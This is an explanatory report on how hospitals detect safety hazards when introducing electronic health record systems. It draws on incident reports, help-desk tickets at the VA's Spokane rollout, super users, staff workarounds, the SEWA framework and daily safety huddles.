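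The kinds of failure reported also depend on who reports them. Meeks and colleagues classed 74 of their 100 cases as unsafe technology and 25 as unsafe use of it. In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020) studied the same health system a few years later and found nearly the reverse, with 83% of safety concerns involving use. They used 214 root cause analyses, which are formal inquiries into why something went wrong, and looked only at delayed diagnoses in outpatients. That difference in subject explains some of the contrast, and some of the rest is probably because most of the earlier reports came through IT staff.

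Sparnon and Marella made a similar comparison with a US Food and Drug Administration database of medical device problems. Engineers write most of the reports in that database. Wrong data entry accounted for 47% of the problems in Pennsylvania and 3% of those in the federal database, while software that didn't function properly accounted for 1% and 32%. Sparnon and Marella's explanation is that nurses and doctors know when they have typed the wrong thing but rarely know enough to suspect a faulty component. This is convincing, even though the databases also cover different products, since imaging systems count as medical devices and record systems don't. A high share of user error in incident reports may therefore partly reflect who wrote them.

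The Finnish team tried to sort reports into eight known types of software error but had to add categories as they read. Of the 427 reports from after go-live that they could classify, 89 concerned the part of the record that handles medication. Another 96 involved data passing between systems, and 35 of those arose between different record systems within the hospital district, partly because the new one had gone live at only one site. Switching one site at a time should limit the damage from a bad rollout, but it had also caused failures. The team found these because staff had described events in their own words. However, free-text reports can omit important details, and the team set aside 74 of the 501 relevant reports because they contained too little information.

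Lindén-Lahti and colleagues followed medication errors at Helsinki University Hospital as it introduced Apotti, a record system built on Epic's software, in stages from November 2018. (Palojoki and colleagues don't name their hospital, but the dates and the authors' employers point to the same rollout, so the two studies aren't independent.) Reports of medication errors rose briefly at each stage and soon returned to their earlier level, but the total didn't show that the kinds of errors had changed. Reports of mistakes in ordering and prescribing rose, while reports of mistakes in dispensing and giving drugs fell, which fits with the barcode scanning that many wards had started.

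Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, rose from 14th to 5th among the drugs that appeared most often in error reports, even though the hospital was using less of it. Patients often take different doses on different days of the week, which the old system could record in a single order. In Apotti, the new system, a doctor had to create two orders and link them, and couldn't simply carry over the patient's home prescription. The hospital learned of this specific problem from the written descriptions in the reports, and could then look for other drugs with varying doses, such as bisoprolol, a heart drug that some patients take in unequal morning and evening amounts.

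Some of the shift in Helsinki came from a change to the reporting form early in 2021, when the hospital removed the category "documenting error" and divided those cases among the others, including ordering and prescribing. That change can't account for levothyroxine, but it makes the trend in ordering errors harder to interpret. Doctors filed 5% of all medication error reports over the study period, but 38% of the reports about severe errors involving Apotti, presumably because so many of the new problems arose while they were ordering drugs.

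### What a rising count can mean

The number of software-related reports that an analyst finds, $R$, is the product of four quantities:

$$R = E \times n \times f \times t$$

Here $E$ is the number of errors that involve the software, $n$ is the share that staff notice, $f$ is the share of noticed errors that somebody reports, and $t$ is the share of those reports that an analyst can recognise as software-related. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 such errors in a year. Staff notice 20% of them and report 5% of those, and an analyst can recognise 40% of the reports as software-related, which gives 40 reports. The next year the number of errors halves and staff still notice 20% of them, but after a safety campaign they report 15% of what they notice, and an analyst can recognise 60% of the reports. The count of software-related reports more than doubles, to 90.

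In Pennsylvania, reports involving electronic records rose from 555 in 2010 to 1,142 in 2011. A greater general willingness to report can't explain much of that rise, because across all types of incident the state's acute care facilities filed only 1% more reports of harmless events and 7% more reports of harmful ones in 2011 than in 2010. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report* for 2011 also notes that reporting had levelled off. One plausible explanation is that more hospitals were using electronic records, and the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2017) later linked the growth in such reports to wider adoption. Another is that staff had become readier to name the software as a cause. Neither would mean that the software was becoming more dangerous for each patient. Checking that would require the number of patients or orders the systems handled each year, which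 the reports don't include.

Of the 3,099 Pennsylvania reports found by the keyword search, 16 (0.5%) involved harm to a patient, compared with about 3.5% of all the state's reports. Staff may catch most software-related errors in time. But the low rate may also understate the harm, because someone reporting a serious injury may concentrate on the injury and not mention the software, and the search would then miss the report.

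The Finnish figures allow a better test, because the same team read all the reports before and after the change. Reports involving the record system rose from 82 in the six months before go-live to 501 in the six months after, while all other reports fell from 493 to 410. If staff had simply become more willing to report, the other reports should have risen too. Some of the fall may be relabelling, with staff blaming the new system for incidents they would once have attributed to something else. But even if relabelling accounted for the whole fall of 83, reports involving the record system would still have risen from 82 to 418, about fivefold. A real increase in problems is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the rise, although staff may have been especially ready to report a new system they disliked.

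Comparing hospitals by their report counts is even riskier. Westbrook and colleagues audited two Sydney hospitals, and the one with more incident reports had the lower error rate. Counts also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Reports from a Norwegian home care unit increased after its leaders encouraged staff to file them. In Helsinki, reports of all kinds fell in 2020 for the first time in several years, which Lindén-Lahti and colleagues attribute to the pandemic. A change in how analysts count can also make figures from different years impossible to compare. In *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, Lawes and Grissinger (2017) analysed 889 Pennsylvania reports from the first half of 2016. That looks like another large increase since 2011, but they counted medication errors for which the report listed health IT as a contributing factor, whereas the earlier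 figures came from a keyword search across all types of event.

Auditing a small sample of patient records before and after go-live would settle most of these doubts about prescribing errors. At the rate in the Sydney hospitals, 500 patient records would contain about 80 prescribing errors that could have caused harm, and staff would have reported about one of them. If the number of errors doubled, the audit would show it clearly, while incident reports might rise only from one to two.

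## What do help desks and support staff on the wards see?

On 24 October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched on a new record system at its hospital in Spokane, Washington. The hospital is small, with 24 beds, a 34-bed nursing home and four outlying clinics. In just over five months, users logged more than 38,700 tickets about the new system, or roughly 240 a day. Someone who calls a help desk doesn't have to decide whether a patient was at risk or admit to a mistake, so tickets could reveal many faults that never reach the incident reporting system. Spokane's tickets contained evidence of hazards, but the service desk was badly placed to act on it.

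### What became of Spokane's tickets

Spokane was the first hospital to replace the record system that the VA had built itself. Cerner supplied the new system under a $10 billion contract and also ran the service desk. The VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), soon received complaints about medication and the coordination of care, and it opened two inspections in January 2021. The inspectors searched the tickets for key terms from the complaints and read the 4,094 that matched. VA OIG's *Ticket Process Concerns and Underlying Factors Contributing to Deficiencies* (2022) reports the status of the tickets related to the complaints as of 31 March 2021. The counts in brackets are calculated from its percentages.

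| | Medication | Care coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets reviewed | 221 | 210 |
| Closed | 77% (170) | 70% (147) |
| Cancelled | 9% (20) | 21% (44) |
| Still open | 14% (31) | 9% (19) |
| Closed with no documented resolution | 33% of those closed (56) | 1% (about 2) |

A third of the closed medication tickets had no documented resolution, though a manager who saw only the totals would have thought that the service desk had dealt with nearly nine tickets in ten. A much smaller share of closed care coordination tickets lacked a documented resolution, but a closing note can also show that the problem hasn't been fixed. One ticket about incomplete instructions for patients ended with the comment "Closing but are meeting early next week on processes moving forward". All these figures cover subjects that people had complained about, so the service desk may have handled the rest of the 38,700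 tickets better.

The cancellations are also hard to interpret. Service-desk staff cancelled some tickets because they duplicated others, and some because the user had stopped reporting the issue. Cancelling duplicates is routine, but the number of duplicates is the simplest guide to how many people a fault affects. A user who stops reporting may just have given up. Staff from across the hospital told the VA's acting health chief during a January 2021 visit that they had given up after 90 days.

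### Why so many tickets led nowhere

The inspectors found five faults in the process. The most basic was that service-desk staff had no copy of the system as Spokane's users saw it, although Cerner kept a copy of the US military's version. When staff couldn't reproduce a problem, they closed the ticket. One note read "The issue is not reproducible; client will reach out if issue happens again". The VA replied that the service desk did have a copy, but the inspectors stood by their finding and asked for evidence. The VA's own analysts had spent about 30 days on each safety problem in the old system. Nobody could do that for 240 tickets a day, so the service desk would also have needed a way to pick out the few that mattered most.

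Service-desk staff also closed tickets too early. One user asked five times for an alert when the status of a referral changed, and staff closed or cancelled all five tickets. According to a note on one of them, filed in February 2021, enhancements in July would solve the problem. In the meantime, a doctor might not learn that a referral had stalled. The inspectors were concerned that nobody had seen the need for a stopgap.

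Users also rarely heard back about the problems they reported. Under Cerner's contract, a ticket was completely resolved only when the VA had confirmed the fix, but staff described tickets "going into the void". Confirmation matters because a fix can appear to work and then fail. For example, when staff at Spokane corrected a veteran's address, the system restored the outdated one at midnight, so a check that afternoon would have missed the problem.

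Many users stopped filing tickets and found workarounds instead. A senior VA official who visited in May 2021 found that others, frustrated with the tickets, were increasingly recording software problems in the patient-safety reporting system. A rise in incident reports can therefore mean that the help desk is failing, which is one more reason not to treat the count as a measure of safety.

### When a hazard counts as a request for improvement

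The fifth fault was the slow process for changing the software. The VA and Cerner sorted tickets into "incidents" and "change requests", using definitions that didn't mention harm to patients. An incident was something that had stopped working or a disruption to people's work. A change request asked for an enhancement or a different configuration to improve the user's experience.

Any user could report an incident, but only a supervisor or super user could submit a change request. The hospital's informatics team then had to approve it. Requests also went to VA specialists and to joint committees with the Department of Defense, which uses the same software, unless they were for a routine, pre-approved type of change. This could take weeks or months. The VA drew a diagram to explain the process to hospital staff, and the inspectors reprinted it to show how confusing it was. Staff had submitted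 621 change requests by 5 February 2021. A VA leader who analysed them found that 23% had been open for more than 30 days and that the service desk had cancelled almost a third.

Sorting tickets this way can hide a safety problem, because a dangerous design may work as the vendor intended. *Clinician and Staff Experiences with Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Rinne and Sayre, 2023) describes such a case at the VA's outpatient clinic in Columbus, Ohio, which moved to the same system on 30 April 2022. By default, the medication list dropped a drug as soon as its prescription expired, and at least one patient's seizure medication wasn't renewed as a result. Staff reported this as a safety event, but Cerner replied that it wasn't one, saying "That's how the system works".

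Under the definitions used at Spokane, a service desk could easily classify a report of the hidden drugs as a request for improvement, because nothing had broken. The clinician who noticed them would have to find a super user to submit the request, which would join the same queue as requests for more convenient screens.

At Spokane, service-desk staff cancelled some incident tickets, saying they should have been change requests. Whoever filed the ticket then had to start again through somebody else, and presumably some people didn't bother. The inspectors linked 35 of the 46 complaints they upheld to poor usability, which is also the kind of problem Swiss doctors were least likely to report. Usability problems often come from the design, so the most common problems were probably also the most likely to end up in the slower change-request process. Cerner later agreed to send change requests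 to the hospital's committee instead of closing them, and by March 2022 the VA could convert an incident into a change request. These measures should stop requests from disappearing, but they don't shorten the wait for approval.

### Searching tickets for hazards

The tickets helped the inspectors confirm many of the complaints, so the service desk already had evidence of hazards in its files. The 431 tickets in the table make up about 1% of the total. If they all came from the 4,094 that matched a key term, the search returned eight or nine unrelated tickets for every relevant one. The inspectors knew which terms to search for because people had already complained. A service desk in its second week would not have those terms and could miss any fault that nobody had thought of.

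It might be better to read every ticket. At two minutes each, Spokane's 240 a day would take one person eight hours. A clinician doing this could flag any ticket that described a danger to patients, whether it was classed as an incident or a change request. This would cost little compared with the hundreds of extra helpers that a large hospital puts on its wards at go-live.

*Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors* describes a medical practice for children with cancer and blood diseases that encouraged all staff, including those at the front desk, to report malfunctions to the help desk and unsafe situations to a confidential reporting system. Team members reviewed both sets of reports, talked to the IT department and listed ten weaknesses in the record system. They gave priority to those that had contributed to repeated safety events or would probably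 affect many prescribers, and built the ten into five realistic ordering exercises.

It makes sense to read help desk tickets alongside incident reports, because a ticket usually describes what the software did and an incident report describes what happened to the patient. The practice deliberately chose weaknesses that IT couldn't quickly fix. Exercises can teach prescribers to avoid such weaknesses, but new staff will face them until somebody changes the software.

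### Helpers at the elbow

Many problems never become tickets because a colleague solves them on the spot. *An Evaluation of System End-User Support during Implementation* (Kiepek and Sengstack, 2019) describes Vanderbilt's go-live in November 2017. Vanderbilt planned to have 1,636 "at-the-elbow" helpers, who stand beside users as they work. It took 552 from its own staff and hired the other 1,084 through an agency, aiming for one helper to every four prescribers and one to every six nurses. Many of the agency's helpers did not know the software. Vanderbilt let 300 of them go during training and another 250 in the first five days.

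The system for passing on news worked better. Vanderbilt divided its sites into 91 zones and recruited almost 200 zone leaders to cover them day and night in 12-hour shifts. Zone leaders toured their areas, collected problems from the helpers and took them to a command centre, which sent updates back through the zone leaders. They also met at the start and end of each shift. A problem that a helper noticed on one ward at night could therefore reach the whole organisation by morning. The command centre began with one telephone in the corner of an open area, but by the second day it needed its own room and three more lines.

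Zone leaders filled in 4,243 end-of-shift surveys over the first three weeks. The average score for users' satisfaction rose from 1.90 out of 5 on the first day to 3.55 within two weeks. But zone leaders gave these scores on the users' behalf, and satisfaction would probably have risen anyway as people got used to the software. (Another published score, 0.96 on a scale that starts at 1, must be a mistake.)

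The survey covered new ways of working, the main difficulties of the shift and the quality of the agency's helpers. Kiepek and Sengstack don't list patient safety among its topics, and they call for research on how this kind of support affects patient safety. If the survey had included a question about whether the software had put a patient at risk, Vanderbilt would have had thousands of answers from people who had just spent 12 hours touring the wards.

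Vanderbilt still needed people on the wards long after the first three weeks. Four months after the hospital's record system, eStar, went live, VUMC's *eStar stabilization effort making strong progress* (2018) reported that the vendor, Epic, had just advised the hospital to keep up visits to the wards, both to solve issues and to "deepen understanding of problems". That August the hospital also launched a group of clinician champions. Their tasks include identifying local issues and deciding which matter most, according to VUMC's *Clinician Champion program aims to boost comfort with eStar* (2018).

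### What studies of super users measure

Super users are well placed to notice hazards because colleagues bring them problems all day. Yuan and colleagues spent 115 hours observing super users and other clinicians on two wards and interviewed 24 people. They measured success with a three-question scale on how easy staff found the software. Scores were higher on the ward where super users had volunteered than on the one where managers had picked them. That result can help a hospital choose super users, but it doesn't show how many faults the super users caught.

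Making users comfortable with a system may conflict with finding its faults. On the ward with the higher scores, super users mostly spoke well of the system, and one told colleagues that it was safer for patients. Yuan and colleagues class spreading negative opinions about the software as a behaviour that undermines its introduction. But a super user who complains about a screen may be giving a useful warning of a fault. Colleagues who keep hearing that the system is great may also hesitate to criticise it.

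Super users also get tired. One nurse described a super user who became so irritable that colleagues stopped asking for help, and a super user nobody goes to won't hear about new problems. At the four health systems that Rinne and colleagues studied, super users often had no funding or protected time for the role. A urology clinic was an exception, with at least 12 super users in the first week, none of whom had patients to see.

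*The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services*, a 2024 review, found only four quantitative studies of staff who promote or support new technology. One calculated that using super users cut labour costs by 31.8%, and another looked at compliance with infection-prevention practices. In a Norwegian study, 82% of care workers said they could confidently give feedback on a new system to a manager or super user. That figure measures whether people feel able to report problems, not how many hazards they report. Researchers have mostly studied whether support staff make a rollout cheaper or more pleasant, and have seldom counted the hazards those staff find.

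### Informaticians and pharmacists

Clinical informaticians work between clinicians and software developers. They teach users, look after the systems and pass on requests for changes, and many used to be nurses. They ought to be good at spotting when bad design causes a user's slip. *Clinical Informatics Team Members' Perspectives on Health Information Technology Safety* (Recsky, Rush and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups with ten members of a team in western Canada. Many of them hadn't thought about their work in this way. Some had dismissed safety reports as user error. Others had assumed safety wasn't part of their role, and one believed "internal auditors" dealt with it.

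Since 2016 the informatics team's employer had asked on its incident form whether a computer was involved. Such a question avoids the need for a keyword search, which probably missed many reports in Pennsylvania. But the informaticians still received few reports, and some had little to do with the software. From 2019 to 2021 a researcher with experience in patient safety worked inside the team, taught its members to look for causes beyond the user and helped them set up "safety huddles" to discuss reported events. Members looked after different systems and clinics, so in the huddles they learned of faults elsewhere that might also occur in their own area.

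The same researcher ran the focus groups, so participants had some reason to be kind about the project. The study also measured participants' opinions of the project, not whether they found more hazards. Their admission that they used to blame users is more convincing because it doesn't flatter them, and it suggests that a report can reach the right people and still lead to no action.

Pharmacists can see what happens to an order after the doctor has signed it. In Columbus, the system sometimes invalidated a doctor's electronic signature for no apparent reason. The doctor believed the order had gone through while the patient waited for the drug. Only the pharmacy could see that the signature had failed, and it could only ask the doctor to authorise the drug again, which sometimes caused a week's delay. At Spokane, some outpatient drug orders failed to process and looked missing to everyone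 outside the pharmacy. A pharmacist who repeatedly has to chase signatures may recognise a fault before any one doctor does. But neither the inspectors nor Rinne and Sayre counted how many faults pharmacists caught or passed on.

### How the Columbus clinic kept its own list

Rinne and Sayre surveyed the clinic's roughly 1,500 staff a month before go-live and again three and ten months after. They also held 102 interviews and shorter check-ins with 27 people. The share of respondents who thought the record system helped keep patients safe fell from 70% before go-live to 4% at three months, and was still 4% at ten. These are opinions, and fewer than a third of staff replied to each survey. But the response rate hardly changed, so an increase in replies from unhappy staff is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

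The interviews show how ticket counts can miss an everyday problem. One person estimated that the system froze 15 or 16 times a day for each user. Colleagues had stopped reporting the freezes because every ticket took another five minutes and nothing changed. Reporting every freeze would have taken each user well over an hour a day. Swiss doctors reported crashes and slow systems more reliably than almost anything else, but this may be true only when such problems are fairly rare.

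Staff also found it harder to help each other. The old system looked almost the same to everyone, but the new one gave each role its own screens. One staff member who used to help colleagues said, "I am not able to see what they see". Staff relied heavily on a chat channel set up by VA employees who had come to support the clinic, some of them from Spokane. The channel gave staff quick answers and let them search earlier ones. But a question answered in chat may never become a ticket, so the people who could fix the fault may not hear of it.

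Before go-live, the clinic's chief of staff had set up a "clinic incident command", much as a hospital would for a disaster. It met daily at the busiest time. Service chiefs, nurses, pharmacists and informatics staff took part, along with Cerner's project lead and people from the VA's national councils. The group kept its own list of tickets and safety risks. When one manager described a problem, others often realised they had it too, and the group could investigate it once for everybody. Members could also use the list to challenge Cerner when the company closed a ticket without fixing the fault.

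This arrangement directly addressed some of the faults that inspectors had found at Spokane, and one member thought every site should copy it. The only evidence for it is opinions like this one, because nobody published a count of the hazards it found or the false closures it caught. Its members also had no power to repair the software. Columbus staff had understood that Cerner had fixed a fault found at Spokane that let nurses order drugs without a doctor's approval, but when Columbus went live, they found that nurses could still do it. Ten months later, clinicians still found it easy to miss a drug when checking a patient's medication list, despite five or six months of assurances that a fix was coming.

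## What do workarounds show about a new system?

Staff at Spokane who gave up on filing tickets worked around the faults so they could keep treating patients. A workaround can reveal a fault that nobody reports. For example, a doctor at a large Dutch university hospital wanted a patient to take 3.75 mg of prednisone, a steroid, each day, which is one and a half 2.5 mg tablets. The record system offered only 2.5 mg or 5 mg, so the doctor ordered 2.5 mg and typed the real dose into several text fields.

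*Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) describes this case. The doctor told the researchers he was "one hundred percent sure" that a medication error would happen to one of his patients sooner or later. The workaround showed exactly where the system didn't match the work. Patients can break a tablet in half, but the hospital had limited the ordering screen to doses that its pharmacy stocked. The workaround also hid this mismatch, because the order went through without any visible failure and left no obvious event to report. The next doctor to open the medication list would find the wrong dose there.

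### Barcodes on doorjambs

In many hospitals, nurses scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging before giving a drug, and the computer compares both with the order. If something doesn't match, the nurse sees an alert and can override it by entering a reason. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied these systems at five American hospitals from 2003 to 2006 and found 15 types of workaround.

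In seven of the 15 workarounds, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they did something the procedure didn't allow. For instance, staff made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on doorjambs and computer carts or wore them on belt rings. A nurse could then scan the barcode of a patient in another room, which defeated the check against giving a drug to the wrong person.

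Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes of workarounds. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Nineteen of the 31 causes could lead a nurse to give a drug without scanning it, so a manager who knows only that nurses skip the scan doesn't know which cause to fix.

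Four of the hospitals supplied their override logs for December 2005. Nurses overrode the system for 31,772 of 307,698 drugs (10.3%). They also overrode the patient check on 6,035 of the 142,203 occasions when they gave a patient one or more drugs (4.2%). (The paper's abstract describes this as 4.2% of patients, but it is a percentage of occasions.) For 24,620 of the drug overrides, more than three-quarters, the only recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan.

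The system also stopped many mistakes. Over a later 12 months at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts, or about 2,000 a month, apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient. There were about 19 overrides in December for every mistake stopped in an average month of that later period. Nurses could easily come to see the scanner as an obstacle even while it was protecting their patients.

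Override logs are not a reliable way to find workarounds. If a nurse overrides the check because a wristband is soaked, the log records the problem. But if the nurse scans a copy of the barcode on the doorjamb instead, the system records a correct scan. Koppel and colleagues list the methods that identified each type of workaround, and a count from that list shows that the logs contributed little.

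| Method | Types of workaround identified (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Watching staff at work | 13 |
| Failure analysis by a staff team | 13 |
| Taking part in staff meetings | 10 |
| Interviews | 6 |
| Override logs | 3 |

In the failure analysis, a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers mapped the whole process and listed 202 ways it could fail, 92 of them involving the barcode system. The comparison between methods isn't quite fair, because the researchers had a failure analysis from only one hospital and logs from the other four. The nurses also knew someone was watching them, which probably made them more careful. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals, which should reduce that effect.

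Staff had complained about most of these problems, committees had discussed them and vendors knew of many, but workarounds had kept them from becoming urgent.

### Twenty screens for one patient's drugs

Order entry gives staff other reasons to improvise. For *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital that had used the same order-entry system since 1997. They interviewed staff, followed doctors and nurses at work, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They found 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely. Ten arose because information was scattered across screens and separate systems, and 12 because the software's rules didn't fit how people worked.

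Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens. The ordering screen displayed doses in the units that the pharmacy stocked. When the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets of a drug usually taken in doses of 20 or 30 mg, some doctors assumed that 10 mg was a normal dose and ordered it. More than a decade later, the Dutch hospital's ordering screen also depended on what the pharmacy had in stock, though the software was different.

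Nurses were supposed to record each drug as they gave it, but this meant interrupting the drug round, finding a free terminal, logging on, finding the patient and entering a time for every drug. They reported recording up to 60% of drugs later, at the end of the shift or through a nurse manager who entered them in bulk. The chart would still have looked complete, but many doctors knew that the recorded times were unreliable. When timing mattered, they used a workaround of their own and went to ask the nurse.

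The paper's abstract overstates how often doctors encountered these risks. It suggests that three-quarters of them encountered each risk at least weekly. In the full results for eight risks, 51% to 92% of doctors had encountered each risk at least once in the past three months, but only 22% to 55% had encountered it a few times a week or more.

The study covers one hospital and an old system with mostly monochrome screens. It measured risks that staff reported, not injuries, and didn't compare the system with paper. In a press release, the director of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the work, called the findings typical of products early in their implementation (AHRQ 2005). But the hospital had used this system for about five years when the research began. Workarounds may help explain why such problems lasted so long, and Koppel and colleagues list them among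 the things that obscure problems.

### What 200 hours of video recorded

Blijleven and colleagues filmed the screens of 31 doctors, 13 nurses and three clerks at the Dutch hospital, which had introduced its record system in 2015. They recorded about 200 hours of audio and video and interviewed the staff about the reasons for their actions. They identified 15 reasons for workarounds and used them to build a framework, the Sociotechnical EHR Workaround Analysis (SEWA), published in 2019. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers then checked the framework against 62 other studies and extended it in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2022).

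An analyst using SEWA records four things about each workaround:

- **Reason.** The revised version has 22, grouped by whether they come from the person, the technology, the task, the organisation or the physical surroundings.
- **Attributes.** There are eight, including whether staff could have avoided the workaround, whether colleagues share it, whether it leads to others and whether management has approved it.
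- **Scope.** It may affect patients, staff, the organisation or any combination of them.
- **Impact.** The eight types include patient safety, privacy and workload.

The reason for a workaround matters most when choosing a remedy. If a doctor retypes data into letters because she doesn't know the software can import it, she needs training. Training wouldn't help with the prednisone order, because the dose isn't on the list. Under SEWA, that case counts as organisational, since hospital policy had tied the list to the pharmacy's stock.

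The 2017 study rates the likely effects of 49 prominent workarounds. It doesn't add them up, but a count of its ratings gives these totals:

| Effect on | Worse | Better | Negligible | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | 25 (51%) | 1 (2%) | 20 (41%) | 3 (6%) |
| Effectiveness of care | 27 (55%) | 2 (4%) | 17 (35%) | 3 (6%) |
| Efficiency of care | 30 (61%) | 7 (14%) | 11 (22%) | 1 (2%) |

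Only five of the 49 workarounds saved staff time at the patient's expense. Most made the work slower, which suggests that staff used them because they saw no better way to finish the task.

The researchers chose these 49 as examples, so the percentages don't show how common harmful workarounds are. The safety ratings also lean towards harm, because Blijleven and colleagues asked whether a workaround could lead to an incident that might hurt a patient, not whether patients would be safer without it. No one has shown that SEWA helps hospitals fix more problems. Its developers say it still needs testing in practice and a way to decide which workarounds to tackle first.

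### Workarounds in incident reports

Incident reports can reveal workarounds too, but usually only those that went wrong. Jylhä, Bates and Saranto (2016), in *Adverse events and near misses relating to information management in a hospital*, found that incidents in handling patient information were often due to workarounds, such as writing on paper instead of in the electronic record. Their related paper, *Critical factors in the information management process*, covers 813 information incidents that staff at a Finnish university hospital reported in 2008 and 2009. More than half (437) happened while information was passing from one person or place to another. Paper notes are especially likely to fail at that point because the next person may not know they exist.

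In *Nurses’ Medication Administration Workarounds*, Roberts and colleagues examined reports of medication workarounds. The actual or potential result was an extra dose in 86 cases, a missed dose in 14 and something else in nine. Extra doses may be so common because when a nurse gives a drug and records it later, a colleague can give it again in the meantime.

Of those 109 incidents, 77 (70%) reached the patient. This percentage doesn't measure how often workarounds go wrong, because nobody files a report about one that went well. Some staff also work around the reporting system. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* mentions a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error.

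### A paper list of blood results

Suppose a ward's record system shows drug orders on one tab and blood results on another. Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart, so a nurse needs the latest result before giving a patient potassium tablets. Switching tabs for each of 24 patients is slow and easy to forget, so at 7:00 the nurse copies every patient's potassium level onto a sheet of paper and carries it on the drug round.

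The nurse can now check each result at a glance. But if the laboratory posts a new result at 9:00, the sheet will still show the old one. The nurse may also copy a number onto the wrong line, and a colleague who takes over the round may not have the sheet at all. Real workarounds carry similar risks. Blijleven and colleagues saw staff copy data onto paper to avoid switching between tabs, and rated the habit as faster but less safe. In Koppel's 2005 study, nurses recorded some drugs, especially insulin, outside the main chart, and information sometimes got lost.

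Whether the list makes patients safer depends on the alternative. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous result, and nurses using only the screen overlook eight of them. With the list they overlook two, but out-of-date or miscopied numbers mislead them about another three, for five errors in all. If the hospital bans the list and leaves the screen unchanged, errors return to eight. If it puts the potassium result beside the drug order, nurses might overlook only two. These numbers are invented, but they show how a workaround can be safer than the current design and more dangerous than a better one.

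An observer would notice the sheet within one drug round but might not know why the nurse needed it. An interviewer could find out if the nurse thought to mention it. After a few months, though, the sheet may seem like a normal part of the job. Koppel and colleagues warn that their study may have missed workarounds that had become accepted as best practice.

The system's logs would show one nurse opening 24 sets of results in a row at 7:00 and then giving drugs without reopening any. An analyst who didn't know about the paper list might conclude that the nurse wasn't checking results. Once someone has seen the list, the logs could show how many other wards have the same habit. Staff probably wouldn't call the help desk, because the software is working as designed, and would probably file an incident report only after an old number had led to a mistake.

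### Should a hospital forbid them?

Some workarounds protect patients from a bad design or a slow procedure. In an emergency, a nurse may reasonably give a drug without waiting for a working scanner. In the one workaround that the Dutch study rated as improving safety, a doctor asked a colleague to check a draft order for an allergy test because she wasn't sure she had filled it in correctly. Banning such workarounds would remove a safeguard. It would also encourage staff to hide them, so the hospital would lose a sign that something was wrong.

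Banning one workaround can also just lead staff to another. The Dutch hospital refused all paper orders, so its staff devised workarounds inside the computer. An observer can spot a paper order on a desk far more easily than a dose typed into the wrong field.

But staff can't always judge the risk of a workaround from their own experience. A nurse might scan the doorjamb hundreds of times without giving a drug to the wrong patient, and so conclude that it's safe. Patients may also bear a risk they don't know about. The Dutch hospital required doctors to re-enter a do-not-resuscitate order each time a patient was readmitted, in case the patient had changed their mind. Some doctors considered this a waste of time for patients who came back every week, and didn't do it.

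A hospital has good reason to forbid a workaround that disables a safety check, as long as it also removes the reason for the workaround. If nurses scan the doorjamb because the cart doesn't fit through the door, they need a smaller cart. Koppel and colleagues argue that following the policy should almost always be easier than working around it, and that more rules may not help. Changes to equipment and policies reduced several workarounds at the hospitals they studied, though they don't say by how much. But the hospital should leave a habit like the potassium list alone until the screen has the missing feature that the list makes up for.

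### Workarounds with AI tools

AI tools will probably lead to workarounds too. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If its notes are too long, a doctor might paste them into a public chatbot to shorten them, which also sends patient data outside the hospital. If an office expects one person to approve 200 AI-drafted letters a day, that person may start approving them unread. The first workaround is evidence that the notes don't suit their readers, and the second that the office hasn't allowed enough time for review. In both cases the AI tool's own records could look normal, just as scanning records do when a nurse scans a barcode on the doorjamb instead of the patient's wristband.

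The workaround studies described here cover record systems and barcode scanners, and none measured either habit. The 2022 SEWA review predicts that AI will produce new kinds of workaround, but the studies it draws on date from 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Timing data could reveal the most obvious cases of doctors approving notes without reading them. Most people need more than a minute to read a 400-word note, so a doctor who approves one after five seconds can't have read it properly. A doctor who approves it after two minutes may have read it carefully or been on the phone, and even careful readers can miss errors in AI drafts.

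## Which channels find what the others miss?

A midsized American hospital opened in August 2013 and went live with Epic's record system at the same time. Every weekday from then on, a senior manager held a 15-minute meeting where staff discussed what had put patients at risk. Staff could raise a problem without filling in a form or deciding whether it deserved a ticket. Some other methods don't rely on staff to speak up. A hospital can read a sample of patient records, search the system's logs for orders that doctors took back, or enter dangerous orders for invented patients and see whether a warning appears.

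### Fifteen minutes every weekday

Hospitals call such a meeting a huddle. Menon, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Safety huddles to proactively identify and address electronic health record safety*, analysed the notes from this hospital's first year. Between 30 and 40 people came on an average day, including department managers, IT staff and clinicians who wanted to describe an error they had caught. They reviewed problems from the past 24 hours, then those they expected in the next 24. The quality improvement department followed up on unresolved problems, and people at a later huddle heard the outcome.

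Over 249 days, staff raised 3,270 concerns, of which 245 (7.5%) involved the record system. The technology worked incorrectly in 102 of these and didn't work at all in 63. Another 41 were about something missing, and 39 were user errors. In one case, the default on an epidural label was off by a decimal place. When patients moved to another unit, staff there couldn't see their orders. Entering one newborn in the system took an hour and a half, so staff had to order laboratory tests using the procedure meant for outages.

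The record system's share of all concerns fell from 12.6% in the first three months to about 7% in the last three. The number of concerns about the system may have fallen much less than the share, because staff raised more concerns overall as the year went on.

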